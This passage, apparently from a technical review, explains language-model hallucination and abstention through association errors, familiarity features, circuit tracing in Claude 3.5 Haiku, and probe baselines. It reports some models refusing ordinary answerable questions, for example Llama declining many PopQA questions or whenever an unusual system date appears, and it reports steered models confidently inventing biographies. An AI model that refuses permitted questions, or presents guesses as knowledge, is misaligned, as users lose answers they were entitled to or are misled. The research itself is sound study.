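| Memorises and generalises | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

The smoothing model treats facts in the noisy region as random variation and loses them. The memorising model treats two people as similar only if they are practically identical, so its confidence perfectly separates known people from new ones. But like the pure memoriser in the proof by Suzuki and colleagues, it learns no patterns and cannot infer anything about new people.

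The theorem concerns the last row. A model can fit every training example exactly, including the random ones, and still predict well between them, which researchers call benign overfitting. Such a model keeps the facts it has memorised. A threshold of 0.5 works in the noisy region, where a new person gets a value near 0, but fails in the correlated region, where a new person gets about 0.98 and passes. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed threshold τ below 0.98, the probability that a new person in the correlated region passes approaches 1 as the training data grow.

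The paper concludes that a fixed threshold cannot detect hallucinations in the correlated region. This is correct for thresholds below 0.98, but in the limit a threshold of 0.99 would separate the known people, at 1, from the new ones, at 0.98. With a correlation of 90% instead of 99%, the new people would be at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves a wider gap. The theorem explains why an ordinary threshold lets these guesses through, but it does not rule out detection. In practice the gap may be too small to use, because a model trained on finite data also makes errors.

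The theorem also applies only to kernel models and to very wide neural networks that behave like them. These models use fixed features, whereas a language model learns its own. The theorem is about the output f(x), so it doesn't explain why probes failed.

### When a guess is reasonable

Someone could object that a model which answers from the surname has done nothing wrong. If 90% of the people with a surname come from one city, that city is the best guess about a stranger with that name, and in the theorem's correlated region such guesses are right 99% of the time. They would score well even under the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a guess that is 90% likely to be right scores 0.9 − 0.1·3 = 0.6 points on average, while abstaining scores zero.

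The objection is right about the guess. It also points to a limitation of the experiment, which counted every answer about a stranger as a hallucination. The strangers had no true birthplaces, so nobody could measure how often such guesses would be false. The model is at fault for presenting the guess as knowledge. It could honestly say "People with this surname usually come from Moscow", but "She was born in Moscow" suggests that it has information about her in particular, and the reader cannot tell that it doesn't.

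Better calibration would not fix this, because a calibrated model that is 90% confident in its guesses is as confident in the one in ten that is wrong as in the nine that are right. A test that also includes known people can hide the problem. Suppose the model answers one question about each of 100 strangers with 90% confidence and one about each of 100 known people with 100% confidence, and its only errors are about 10 of the strangers. Each wrong answer has lower confidence than the 100 answers about known people and the same confidence as the 90 right answers about strangers. An error detector that uses confidence therefore has an AUROC of (100 + 90/2)/190, or about 0.76, even though it can't distinguish right answers about strangers from wrong ones.

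Those errors are systematic, because the model gets the city wrong for everyone born somewhere other than their surname suggests, and repeating the question won't correct the error. The uncertainty is epistemic, since one sentence about the person would resolve it.

A model can also lose its calibration when the population changes. Suppose people start using it for the records of a country with many immigrants, where only 30% of the people with the surname were born in the expected city. Nothing in the question shows that the pattern has weakened, so the model's confidence stays at 90% while 70 of every 100 answers are wrong. Its guesses are now unwarranted generalisations, and under the same penalty of 3 points, each one scores 0.3 − 0.7·3 = −1.8 on average.

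### Wikipedia as a stand-in for ρ

To find out whether the same thing happens in existing language models, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and three models with public weights, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, on questions from SimpleQA. Nobody knows the value of ρ for a real question, so they estimated the strength of the association from Wikipedia. They ran each question ten times and took the most common answer. A language model then picked out the people, places, organisations and other entities in the question and the answer, and the researchers calculated their Jaccard similarity:

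J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

For example, if 1,000 articles mention at least one of two entities and 50 mention both, J is 0.05. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by J.

In groups with greater overlap, the models rated their own confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and more of the ten answers agreed. For the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the researchers also tested perplexity, entropy, attention scores and probes. All of these became less effective as overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the most overlap.

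One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. "Computer scientist" had a similarity of 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the usual link between the profession and the society. However, Adve's name was also more strongly associated with the wrong society (0.0006) than with the right one (0.0002), so the error may have come from a link to Adve personally rather than from a guess based on surname.

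Co-occurrence is a rough substitute for ρ because true facts also produce it. An article about a physicist will often mention the university where that physicist worked. A model should be more confident and consistent about such a fact, so higher confidence in the top group does not by itself indicate a misleading association. The fall in the detectors' performance is better evidence, since a detector has to separate right answers from wrong ones within each group. But the groups may also differ in how famous their subjects are or how hard the questions are. Unlike with ρ, the researchers did not vary the overlap while holding everything else fixed.

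Simple word counts are also a weak guide to hallucination. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) compared counts from a training corpus with a 7-billion-parameter model's token probabilities, and the probabilities consistently predicted hallucination better. Counts for the words in the question had an AUROC of about 0.6 on general questions, and did not measurably help when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Very frequent answers were often hallucinations, while many rarer ones were genuine names. This fits the idea that a familiar phrase can displace the right answer, but the counts measure how common a phrase is, not how often two phrases appear together.

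### Wrong answers that resemble recall

A more direct way to identify errors of association is to interfere with the model while it answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about real people and things. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the place where the model produces its answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average.

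"Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is their example, since the two names often occur together. (They also offer "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a true statement, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago.) By contrast, if a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland, the answer hardly depends on her name. For LLaMA, the AUROCs for separating each type of error from correct answers were:

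| Signal | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Some of this contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They selected associated errors for a strong flow of information from the name, which correct answers also have, so a probe on attention was unlikely to separate the two well. The probability of the answer was no better than guessing at separating them, and the sorting explains that result less directly. They conclude that these signals mainly show whether a model is using something it has learned about the subject, regardless of whether the answer is true.

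Training the models to decline showed a similar contrast. After LLaMA had learned to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, 28% of questions that led to associated errors, and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it instead to refuse questions that led to associated errors raised its refusal rate on that kind to only 33%. These results, from larger models and real facts, independently support the findings on invented people.

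These errors were especially common for popular subjects, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. LLaMA got about 95% of the questions about the least popular subjects wrong, but only about 1% of those errors were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, it got 48% wrong, and nearly 30% of those errors were associated errors. Users may therefore encounter fewer errors on well-known subjects, but a larger share of those errors will be hard to detect.

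The closest later test of the surname experiment also used fictional people. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) created 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in a fifth. They trained three existing language models further, varying how often one of the shared facts appeared with one person rather than the other. More exposure shifted the models' preference towards that person, even though the fact was true of both. As the imbalance went from none to its maximum, the preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2.

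Tong and colleagues also developed a detector for errors of this kind. In one of their questions, the model had to choose whether a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records, but not with the act All-Stars, was Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model chose him, perhaps because its link between Clapton and the record label was stronger. The detector finds the phrase that most affects the model's choice, removes it and measures how the model's preference changes. If the answer was wrong, removing a misleading phrase such as "Warner Bros. Records" often shifts the preference towards the right person, based on the rest of the question. Removing the decisive phrase behind a right answer tends to leave the model with no clear preference.

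A classifier trained on these changes reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists, compared with 0.518 for semantic entropy. A separate check had shown that the model, Llama 3.1, had learned the facts relevant to these questions. The errors can be detected, but this requires many extra runs of the model for each question. The method works best when the model has learned the right answer and something else in the question overrides it. When the test included facts that the model might not have learned, the AUROC fell to 0.794. Errors about a stranger with a familiar surname are even harder to detect, because the model has no correct birthplace to give when the surname is removed.

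### Objects that are not in the picture

Language models that also take images as input make similar errors. Just as a model may infer a city from a surname, it may report an object because it has detected another that often appears with it in photographs. *Seeing What's Not There* (2025) introduces SpurLens, a system that uses GPT-4 and an object detector to find such misleading cues without human help. The researchers could then ask a model whether a picture contained a fire hydrant, for example, and compare its answers on images with and without a cue.

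The cues caused models both to miss objects and to hallucinate them. A model was more likely to miss an object that appeared without its usual surroundings. When the object was absent, the model hallucinated it more than ten times as often if the cue was present. For example, a model that wrongly reported a hydrant in 1% of pictures without the cue would do so in over 10% of pictures with it.

The model didn't have to guess, as it would with a stranger's birthplace, because the picture showed that there was no hydrant. Even so, in *SpurLens*, a shorter account of the same research, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues tried several prompting strategies to make the models less dependent on the cues, and none proved effective.

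## A language model that takes a familiar name for knowledge

In several language models, researchers have found an internal signal that triggers refusals based on whether the name in the question is familiar. This works well for completely unfamiliar names. But a name can be familiar when the fact in question is not, and the model may then guess.

### Finding features in a language model

The surname experiments used probes, which test for a property the researcher chose in advance. Sparse dictionaries can also reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each layer. A single number is usually involved in many unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed combinations of the numbers.

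A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each list from a few directions in a large dictionary. For activations x, it computes

a = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a·W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Each row of W_dec is one direction, and a holds the amount of each. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of non-zero entries in a)

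Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations equal three times the first direction plus four times the second, or five times the third. The penalty is 2λ for using two directions and λ for using one, so training favours the single direction. A researcher then reads the passages in which that direction is active and works out what they have in common.

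This doesn't show that the model uses the direction. To test that, the researcher adds some of it to the activations while the model is running, which is called steering:

x_new = x + α·d

Adding (0.6, 0.8) five more times would turn (3, 4) into (6, 8). If such a change to a model's activations alters the output as expected, the direction is probably a feature the model uses and not just a pattern in its activations.

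### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for details such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the rest.

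For each direction, they calculated how often it was active on known names and subtracted how often it was active on unknown ones. A direction active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. They scored players, films, cities and songs separately, then chose the directions whose lowest score across the four types was highest. This gave one direction for known names and one for unknown names, both of which worked for all four types. The best directions were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the unknown-name direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a supposed Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

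The researchers also tested the models on 283 songs released after the training data ended. The unknown-name direction was active on 53% of them in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on which they repeated the study. The known-name direction was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The directions therefore distinguish new songs from familiar ones on average, but in each Gemma model nearly half of the new songs did not activate the unknown-name direction.

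To test steering, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Without steering, the model declined some of them. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and altering the model so it could no longer produce this direction greatly reduced them. Adding the known-name direction lowered refusals only slightly, though it led the model to make up details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player. In Llama, adding the known-name direction did not lower refusals at all.

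The effect of steering depends on its strength. When asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model normally answered Berlin, although his was one of the names unknown to it. With moderate steering towards "unknown", it declined to answer, but with somewhat stronger steering it described him as a professional soccer player.

Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, before any training as an assistant, yet the directions also affected refusals in the chat version. The researchers suggest that the later training reused an existing mechanism for recognising names. They also found that this mechanism works partly through attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some of these heads normally carry facts from the name to the place where the model produces its answer. Steering towards "unknown" reduced these heads' attention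 to the name, even when the name was familiar.

### The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary of features doesn't show how they affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to build a replacement model in which 30 million sparse features stand in for Haiku's MLP layers, the parts that process each token separately.

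For a given question, the method calculates how much each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final answer. These effects form an attribution graph, which the researchers cut down to its most important links. For example, when Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph links "Dallas" to "Texas", and then "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

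The replacement only approximates Haiku, so a graph is a hypothesis that the researchers have to test in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

They then asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known athlete. When Haiku was continuing text outside a conversation format, it answered "pickleball". As an assistant, its reply was an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features made the apology more likely. Features that are active in any conversation with a user switched this group on, so refusal appears to be the default. A group of "unknown name" features strengthened the "can't answer" group, and these also seem to be active for any name unless suppressed.

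Features specific to the basketball player Michael Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. Haiku then answered "Basketball".

### A paper that Karpathy did not write

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. The guess was plausible because Karpathy is known for work on deep learning. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind the study, Haiku said it could not confidently name one.

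Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. For Batson none of the "known answer" features were active. Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly:

| Question | Normal response | Change | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate "known" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
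| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" features | Still no refusal |
| A paper by Batson | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | Hallucinates |
| A paper by Karpathy | Names the wrong paper | Strongly suppress "known" features | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit the account. The last one is good evidence that the familiar name helped to prevent a refusal, but weaker evidence that Haiku had not learned a correct answer. Enough steering also made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player, so a refusal under steering does not show that a fact is missing. Haiku may have learned the title of one of Karpathy's own papers but linked his name more strongly to the famous paper. That would be closer to the earlier error about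 Eric Clapton, where a strong association displaced the right answer.

### Why familiarity usually works

A model has usually seen a familiar name many times, in passages that also contained facts about the person or thing named. Familiarity is therefore a reasonable guide to whether the model can answer a question about them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked Bielik-11B, a Polish model, about Polish people and cities whose Wikipedia pages ranged from rarely to heavily visited. The model answered correctly 6% of the time for the least visited tenth and 68% of the time for the most visited tenth.

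The signal depends on the name, but the model's ability to answer depends on the particular fact. If the examples that teach an assistant to decline mostly pair strange names with refusals and familiar names with answers, a rule of declining when the name is unfamiliar fits them as well as a rule of declining when the fact is unknown, just as either water gauge fitted the training data. Only questions about obscure facts about famous people would distinguish the two rules.

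An earlier study of four Bielik models shows how large the gap can be between recognising a name and knowing about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) asked the models who 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones were. In the smallest model, the concentration of internal activity distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.946, yet the model did not describe any of the famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 of the 42. The grading was strict and sometimes penalised cut-off answers, but under a more lenient standard the smallest model still managed only 6. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

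Famous names don't necessarily cause more errors overall. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists that had a right and a wrong candidate. A GPT model chose the wrong candidate less often when that person was the more famous of the two (8.2% of the time) than when he or she was not (13.5%). The paper attributes the errors to specific links, such as one between a person and an award, rather than to fame in general.

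A model can also hallucinate about a name it has never encountered. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) uses questions about invented subjects, such as which constellation the star "Bolo-03459" belongs to. It hypothesises that for some kinds of question a model has learned a general way of getting from subject to answer, so it can easily produce a plausible constellation for a star that does not exist.

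### Newer models and other languages

Brzezinka's graded study covers twelve newer models from four families: Bielik and PLLuM, which are adapted to Polish, and the multilingual Gemma 4 and Qwen3. It uses 1,200 real people and cities and 240 invented ones. In every family, a probe could separate real names from invented ones using the model's activations at the end of the question, before the answer began.

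In the Polish-adapted models, the familiarity score also rose with the number of Wikipedia visits, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text appears to be responsible, since it raised one model's correlation from 0.10 to 0.28. This supports the idea that the signal reflects how much a model has read about someone.

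To test whether what the probes detect depends on the language of the question, Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and applied them to English ones about the same names, and vice versa. The probes kept at least 96% of their AUROC. On names not used in training, they kept 98% to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in Gemma 4. The names were written the same way in both languages, so the test gives little evidence about names that change in translation or are written in another alphabet.

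Steering also worked in Gemma-4-12B, the only model in the main comparison that ever declined to answer. Brzezinka averaged its activations for famous athletes, subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones, and used the difference as a familiarity direction. Without steering, the model declined 24% of questions about famous athletes and 73% of questions about the others. When steered towards "unfamiliar", it declined every question about famous athletes. When steered towards "familiar", it declined none about the others and fluently invented biographies. Steering with random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense.

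These effects are large, but they come from one model and one kind of name, and Brzezinka calculated the direction from the same athletes used in the test. The direction may also reflect related properties, such as whether a name looks real.

### How much the Haiku study explains

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The account of hallucination is based mainly on four questions, about Jordan, Batkin, Karpathy and Batson. It shows that such a circuit can operate in Haiku, but it doesn't establish what share of Haiku's hallucinations the circuit causes.

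The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues likewise used interventions about twice the size of Gemma's own activations. Interventions that large can control the output even if the model normally relies on other signals too.

Attention may account for some of the missing part. The Haiku graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they could not have shown an effect like the one in Gemma, where the unknown-name direction reduced attention to the name. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to explain attention patterns too.

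In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making these graphs on models with public weights, which has made outside checks easier. One such check, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), tested another of the Haiku paper's findings, that the model plans a rhyme before it writes the line. On small open models, steering had a similar effect on the output, but the researchers could not find the features that were supposed to explain it. They also note that the Haiku paper gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, which makes exact replication difficult. A similar effect from steering is therefore not enough to confirm that two models share a circuit.

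For newer models, the evidence is much better for a familiarity signal than for refusal by default. The signal has appeared in Gemma, Llama, Qwen3, Bielik and PLLuM as well as in Haiku. But in Brzezinka's main comparison, the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models did not decline a single question, even though their activations separated real names from invented ones. (The next section returns to signals that a model has but does not act on.)

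Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found something closer to the opposite of Haiku's default. In ten open models, components that favour answering acted in earlier layers, while components that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. The test questions had no answer or lacked the necessary information, so familiarity with a name was not the main issue, but the result gives reason not to assume that every assistant starts from refusal. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models will have more sophisticated ways of tracking what they know, but a newer Claude model's willingness to decline does not show which mechanism is responsible.

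### Familiarity as an uncertainty estimate

A familiarity score is cheap, because it requires only one pass through the question, and it is available before the model has written anything. Semantic entropy requires several complete answers. Brzezinka compared the two on two tasks: separating invented names from real ones, and separating real names that the model mostly got wrong from those it mostly got right. The AUROCs were:

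| Model | Invented names: familiarity probe | Invented names: semantic entropy | Wrong answers: familiarity probe | Wrong answers: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.585 | 0.722 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.480 | 0.914 | 0.806 |

The probe was clearly better than semantic entropy at detecting invented names. Part of its advantage may come from the names' spelling, since a classifier that saw only the letters reached 0.786. Semantic entropy was slightly better at detecting wrong answers in two of the three models. The probe's high score on Qwen3 is uncertain because the model gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of the 240 real names. The table leaves out Gemma 4 because the grader counted most of its refusals as correct answers.

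As with the surnames, a detector can have a good overall AUROC and still miss the errors that matter here. One that flags only unfamiliar names may catch most of a model's wrong answers, but it will miss every error about a familiar person, such as the one about Karpathy.

The strength of a model's response to a name also fails to reveal errors that depend on that name. Cheang and colleagues measured the size of LLaMA's activations for the subject of each question. The activations were about as large for these errors as for correct answers, but around 5% smaller in the middle layers for other errors.

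A signal closer to the answer may do better. Ferrando and colleagues excluded the questions that an older Gemma chat model declined to answer, then looked for directions that separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The best direction was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Its AUROC was 0.73, so it could help predict errors but would miss many of them.

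Familiarity is more useful for deciding when to look something up. If the score is low, the system can search for the person before it answers, which would help with Batkin or an obscure athlete. But a high score doesn't justify skipping the search when the question asks for a specific paper, date or award.

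## Language models that decide when to say "I don't know" from the wrong cue

A model that declines questions about unfamiliar names is using familiarity with the name as a cue for whether it has learned the fact. It can use dates the same way. A language model can't have learned about events after its knowledge cutoff, the point where its training text ends, so it makes sense for it to decline a question about last month's election. But a model that declines only questions about recent events will still guess when asked about an older fact it hasn't learned.

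### Refusals that follow the date

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested for this with ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Tests of this kind often combine easy questions about the time before the cutoff with questions about later events, so "too recent" and "unknown to the model" pick out nearly the same questions. Kazei added obscure questions about earlier facts, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answers were probably in the training text, but a small model was likely to get them wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, gave these results:

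| Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

The model got two thirds of the obscure questions about earlier events wrong and never declined one. It named Konrad Adenauer as chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, when Willy Brandt held the office. Nearly every question about later events mentioned a year, and the refusals almost always opened with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". On PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of general factual questions, the same model declined fewer than 2%, although it answered only about 16% and 27% correctly.

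This suggests that Qwen3 learned to decline in response to recent dates. If the refusals in its training mostly concerned recent events, a rule based on the year would have fitted them as well as one based on missing knowledge. Kazei did not have the training data to check this, and did not ask the same question with different years. The date can't be the whole explanation, because the model gave wrong answers to 246 of the later questions instead of declining.

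The count of 147 refusals is approximate too. It includes the reply "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury", which is a false claim, not an admission of ignorance. A stricter grader with web search reclassified 38 of them as wrong answers. But stricter grading of the later questions doesn't explain why the model attempted every earlier one.

Other small models behaved differently. Of the later questions that each model did not answer correctly, Qwen3 declined 37%, Gemma 2 2B 55% and Llama 3.2 3B 98%. Llama also declined questions that were not about recent events, including about 25 of the 57 earlier questions it did not answer correctly (inferred from the published percentages) and 63% of the questions in PopQA.

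An irrelevant date can make Llama models refuse to answer a question. Many chat systems insert today's date into the hidden instructions before a conversation. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only that date, then asked questions whose answers did not depend on it. The most harmful dates, in years far from the present such as 1941 and 3846, lowered accuracy by up to 36.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 20.8 in Llama 3.2 3B, mostly because the models started declining to answer. Dates from 2024 to 2026 caused no statistically significant loss. No date caused a significant loss in the four other models tested, which did not include Qwen3.

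### What a probe adds to the question

Researchers have often trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be right, and many report accuracies of 80% to 90%. These results seem to support the 2022 claim by Kadavath and colleagues that language models "mostly know what they know". But the activations also carry information about the question, so a probe could learn that the model usually fails on questions that mention 2025, or on questions about cinema, without detecting anything about the model's knowledge.

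Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers that used only information about the question. The probe used the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the first word of the answer. The other classifiers used the question's words or simple features such as its length and the year it mentions, and some also used its subject and Kazei's own difficulty category. The margin is the probe's accuracy minus that of the best question-only classifier.

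For example, Qwen3 failed to give the right answer to 70.0% of the questions in ConfabQA, so a program that always predicts failure is 70.0% accurate. The best question-only classifier reached 80.0% and the probe 82.4%. The probe beat the constant prediction by 12.4 points, but its margin over the question-only classifier was only 2.4. The margins in percentage points were:

| What the probe predicts | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
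|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer or not, ConfabQA | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, ConfabQA | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| Right answer or not, PopQA | 4.4 | not tested | 24.9 |
| Right answer or not, TriviaQA | 9.6 | not tested | 21.3 |

Very small margins mean little, because Kazei used the best of about 29 layers for each probe. With randomly shuffled labels, this choice alone gave the probe an average lead of 0.6 points.

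Llama's large margins on PopQA and TriviaQA are much better evidence of a signal about correctness. They remained at 20.8 and 17.7 points when Kazei left out the questions that Llama declined. A Llama probe trained on one set of questions also kept 81% of its lead over a constant prediction when Kazei applied it to the other sets. In the same test, the Qwen3 and Gemma probes did worse on average than a constant prediction.

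Size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model but had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei thinks Llama's later training is the most plausible cause, because Meta generated refusals for questions that the model had confidently answered wrongly. The technical reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. However, the model families differ in many other ways, so only a comparison of two training methods on the same base model could settle this.

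Someone who studied only Llama could therefore conclude that models know what they know, while someone who studied only Qwen3 could conclude that they barely do. Even Llama's margin may be partly due to a weak text classifier, since Kazei acknowledges that a better one might extract more information from the question. For instance, a classifier with data on which people are famous could predict many of a model's failures. Probes also failed on strangers whose surnames suggested an answer.

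Comparing several answers to the same question is a stricter control, because the question's difficulty is the same for each answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used this control on models that run their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, the activations added only about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that included features of the question. On 73 pairs of answers to the same question, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.740, while the baseline was right about 52% of the time. Some of the signal was therefore specific to the individual answer, although 73 pairs is a small sample.

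### What the refusal probe detects

The margins of 7.4 and 16.3 points for refusals are harder to interpret as self-knowledge, because the probe is predicting what the model is about to do. In Qwen3, the direction the probe found in the last layer mainly promotes the word "as", which begins most of the model's refusals.

Kazei added this direction to the model's activations on 30 later questions that the model had answered wrongly. At a high enough strength, nearly all the new answers opened like refusals, but only 30% of them were refusals. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the model began "As of 2024" and then named the wrong person. Forcing the first word to be "As", without changing the activations, produced refusals 37% of the time.

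Pushing the activations the other way turned up to 77% of refusals into wrong answers. The refusals had not been blocking facts that the model could otherwise recall. When Kazei applied the same push to questions the model had answered correctly, at least 93% of those answers stayed correct. The direction controls how an answer opens but has much less effect on whether the model can produce the fact.

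### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or declines. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in KUQ concern topics such as unsolved problems and future events. In SQuAD 2.0, the passage provided lacks the answer, and in MuSiQue, its creators removed one of the documents needed to answer the question.

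Before a model writes its first token, it assigns a logit z to every token it could write. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that begin refusals, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. For a question x, they defined the commit-abstain margin as

Δ(x) = (highest z among answering tokens) − (highest z among declining tokens)

If the highest logit among answering tokens is 18, for "The", and the highest among declining tokens is 15, for "Unfortunately", then Δ is 3 and the model begins an answer. The sign of Δ correctly predicted whether the models would answer or decline in 97.6% of cases.

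Δ was usually higher for answerable questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.811 for separating them from unanswerable ones, but it was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, meaning the models tended to answer them. The paper concentrates on these errors, but averaging its published figures shows that the models also leaned towards declining about 29% of the answerable questions. A general bias towards answering was therefore not their main problem, and moving the threshold would reduce one error but increase the other.

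To locate the components behind Δ, the researchers used the fact that each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to a running total. They could therefore calculate approximately how much each component contributed to Δ. They selected 72 to 87 promising components in each model and gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. The search had three steps:

1. Adjust the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
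2. Continue from there in two separate runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and one with added pressure to close every gate.
3. Keep the components whose gates resist the pressure. A gate that stays open marks a "commitment-promoting" component, and one that stays closed marks an "abstention-promoting" component.

The components that passed make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Nguyen and colleagues base their account of early commitment and late correction partly on where these components lie in the network.

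The labels can be misleading. The search closes a gate if the component raises Δ more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. In an example from the paper, a component adds 0.3 to Δ on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones, so it counts as "abstention-promoting" even though it favours answering in both cases.

Removing the "commitment-promoting" components also made the model answer more often, the opposite of what their name suggests. It switched 31.7% of all test questions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The AUROC of Δ fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed random components. The "commitment-promoting" components seem to help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than simply push it to answer.

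The effects of amplifying the components matched their labels better. When the researchers made the commitment-promoting components up to three times as strong, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered rose from 30% to 42%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components lowered it to 20%. The experiments support the claim that the circuit influences the decision, but the account of early commitment and late correction is more speculative.

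### A small policy trained on the circuit

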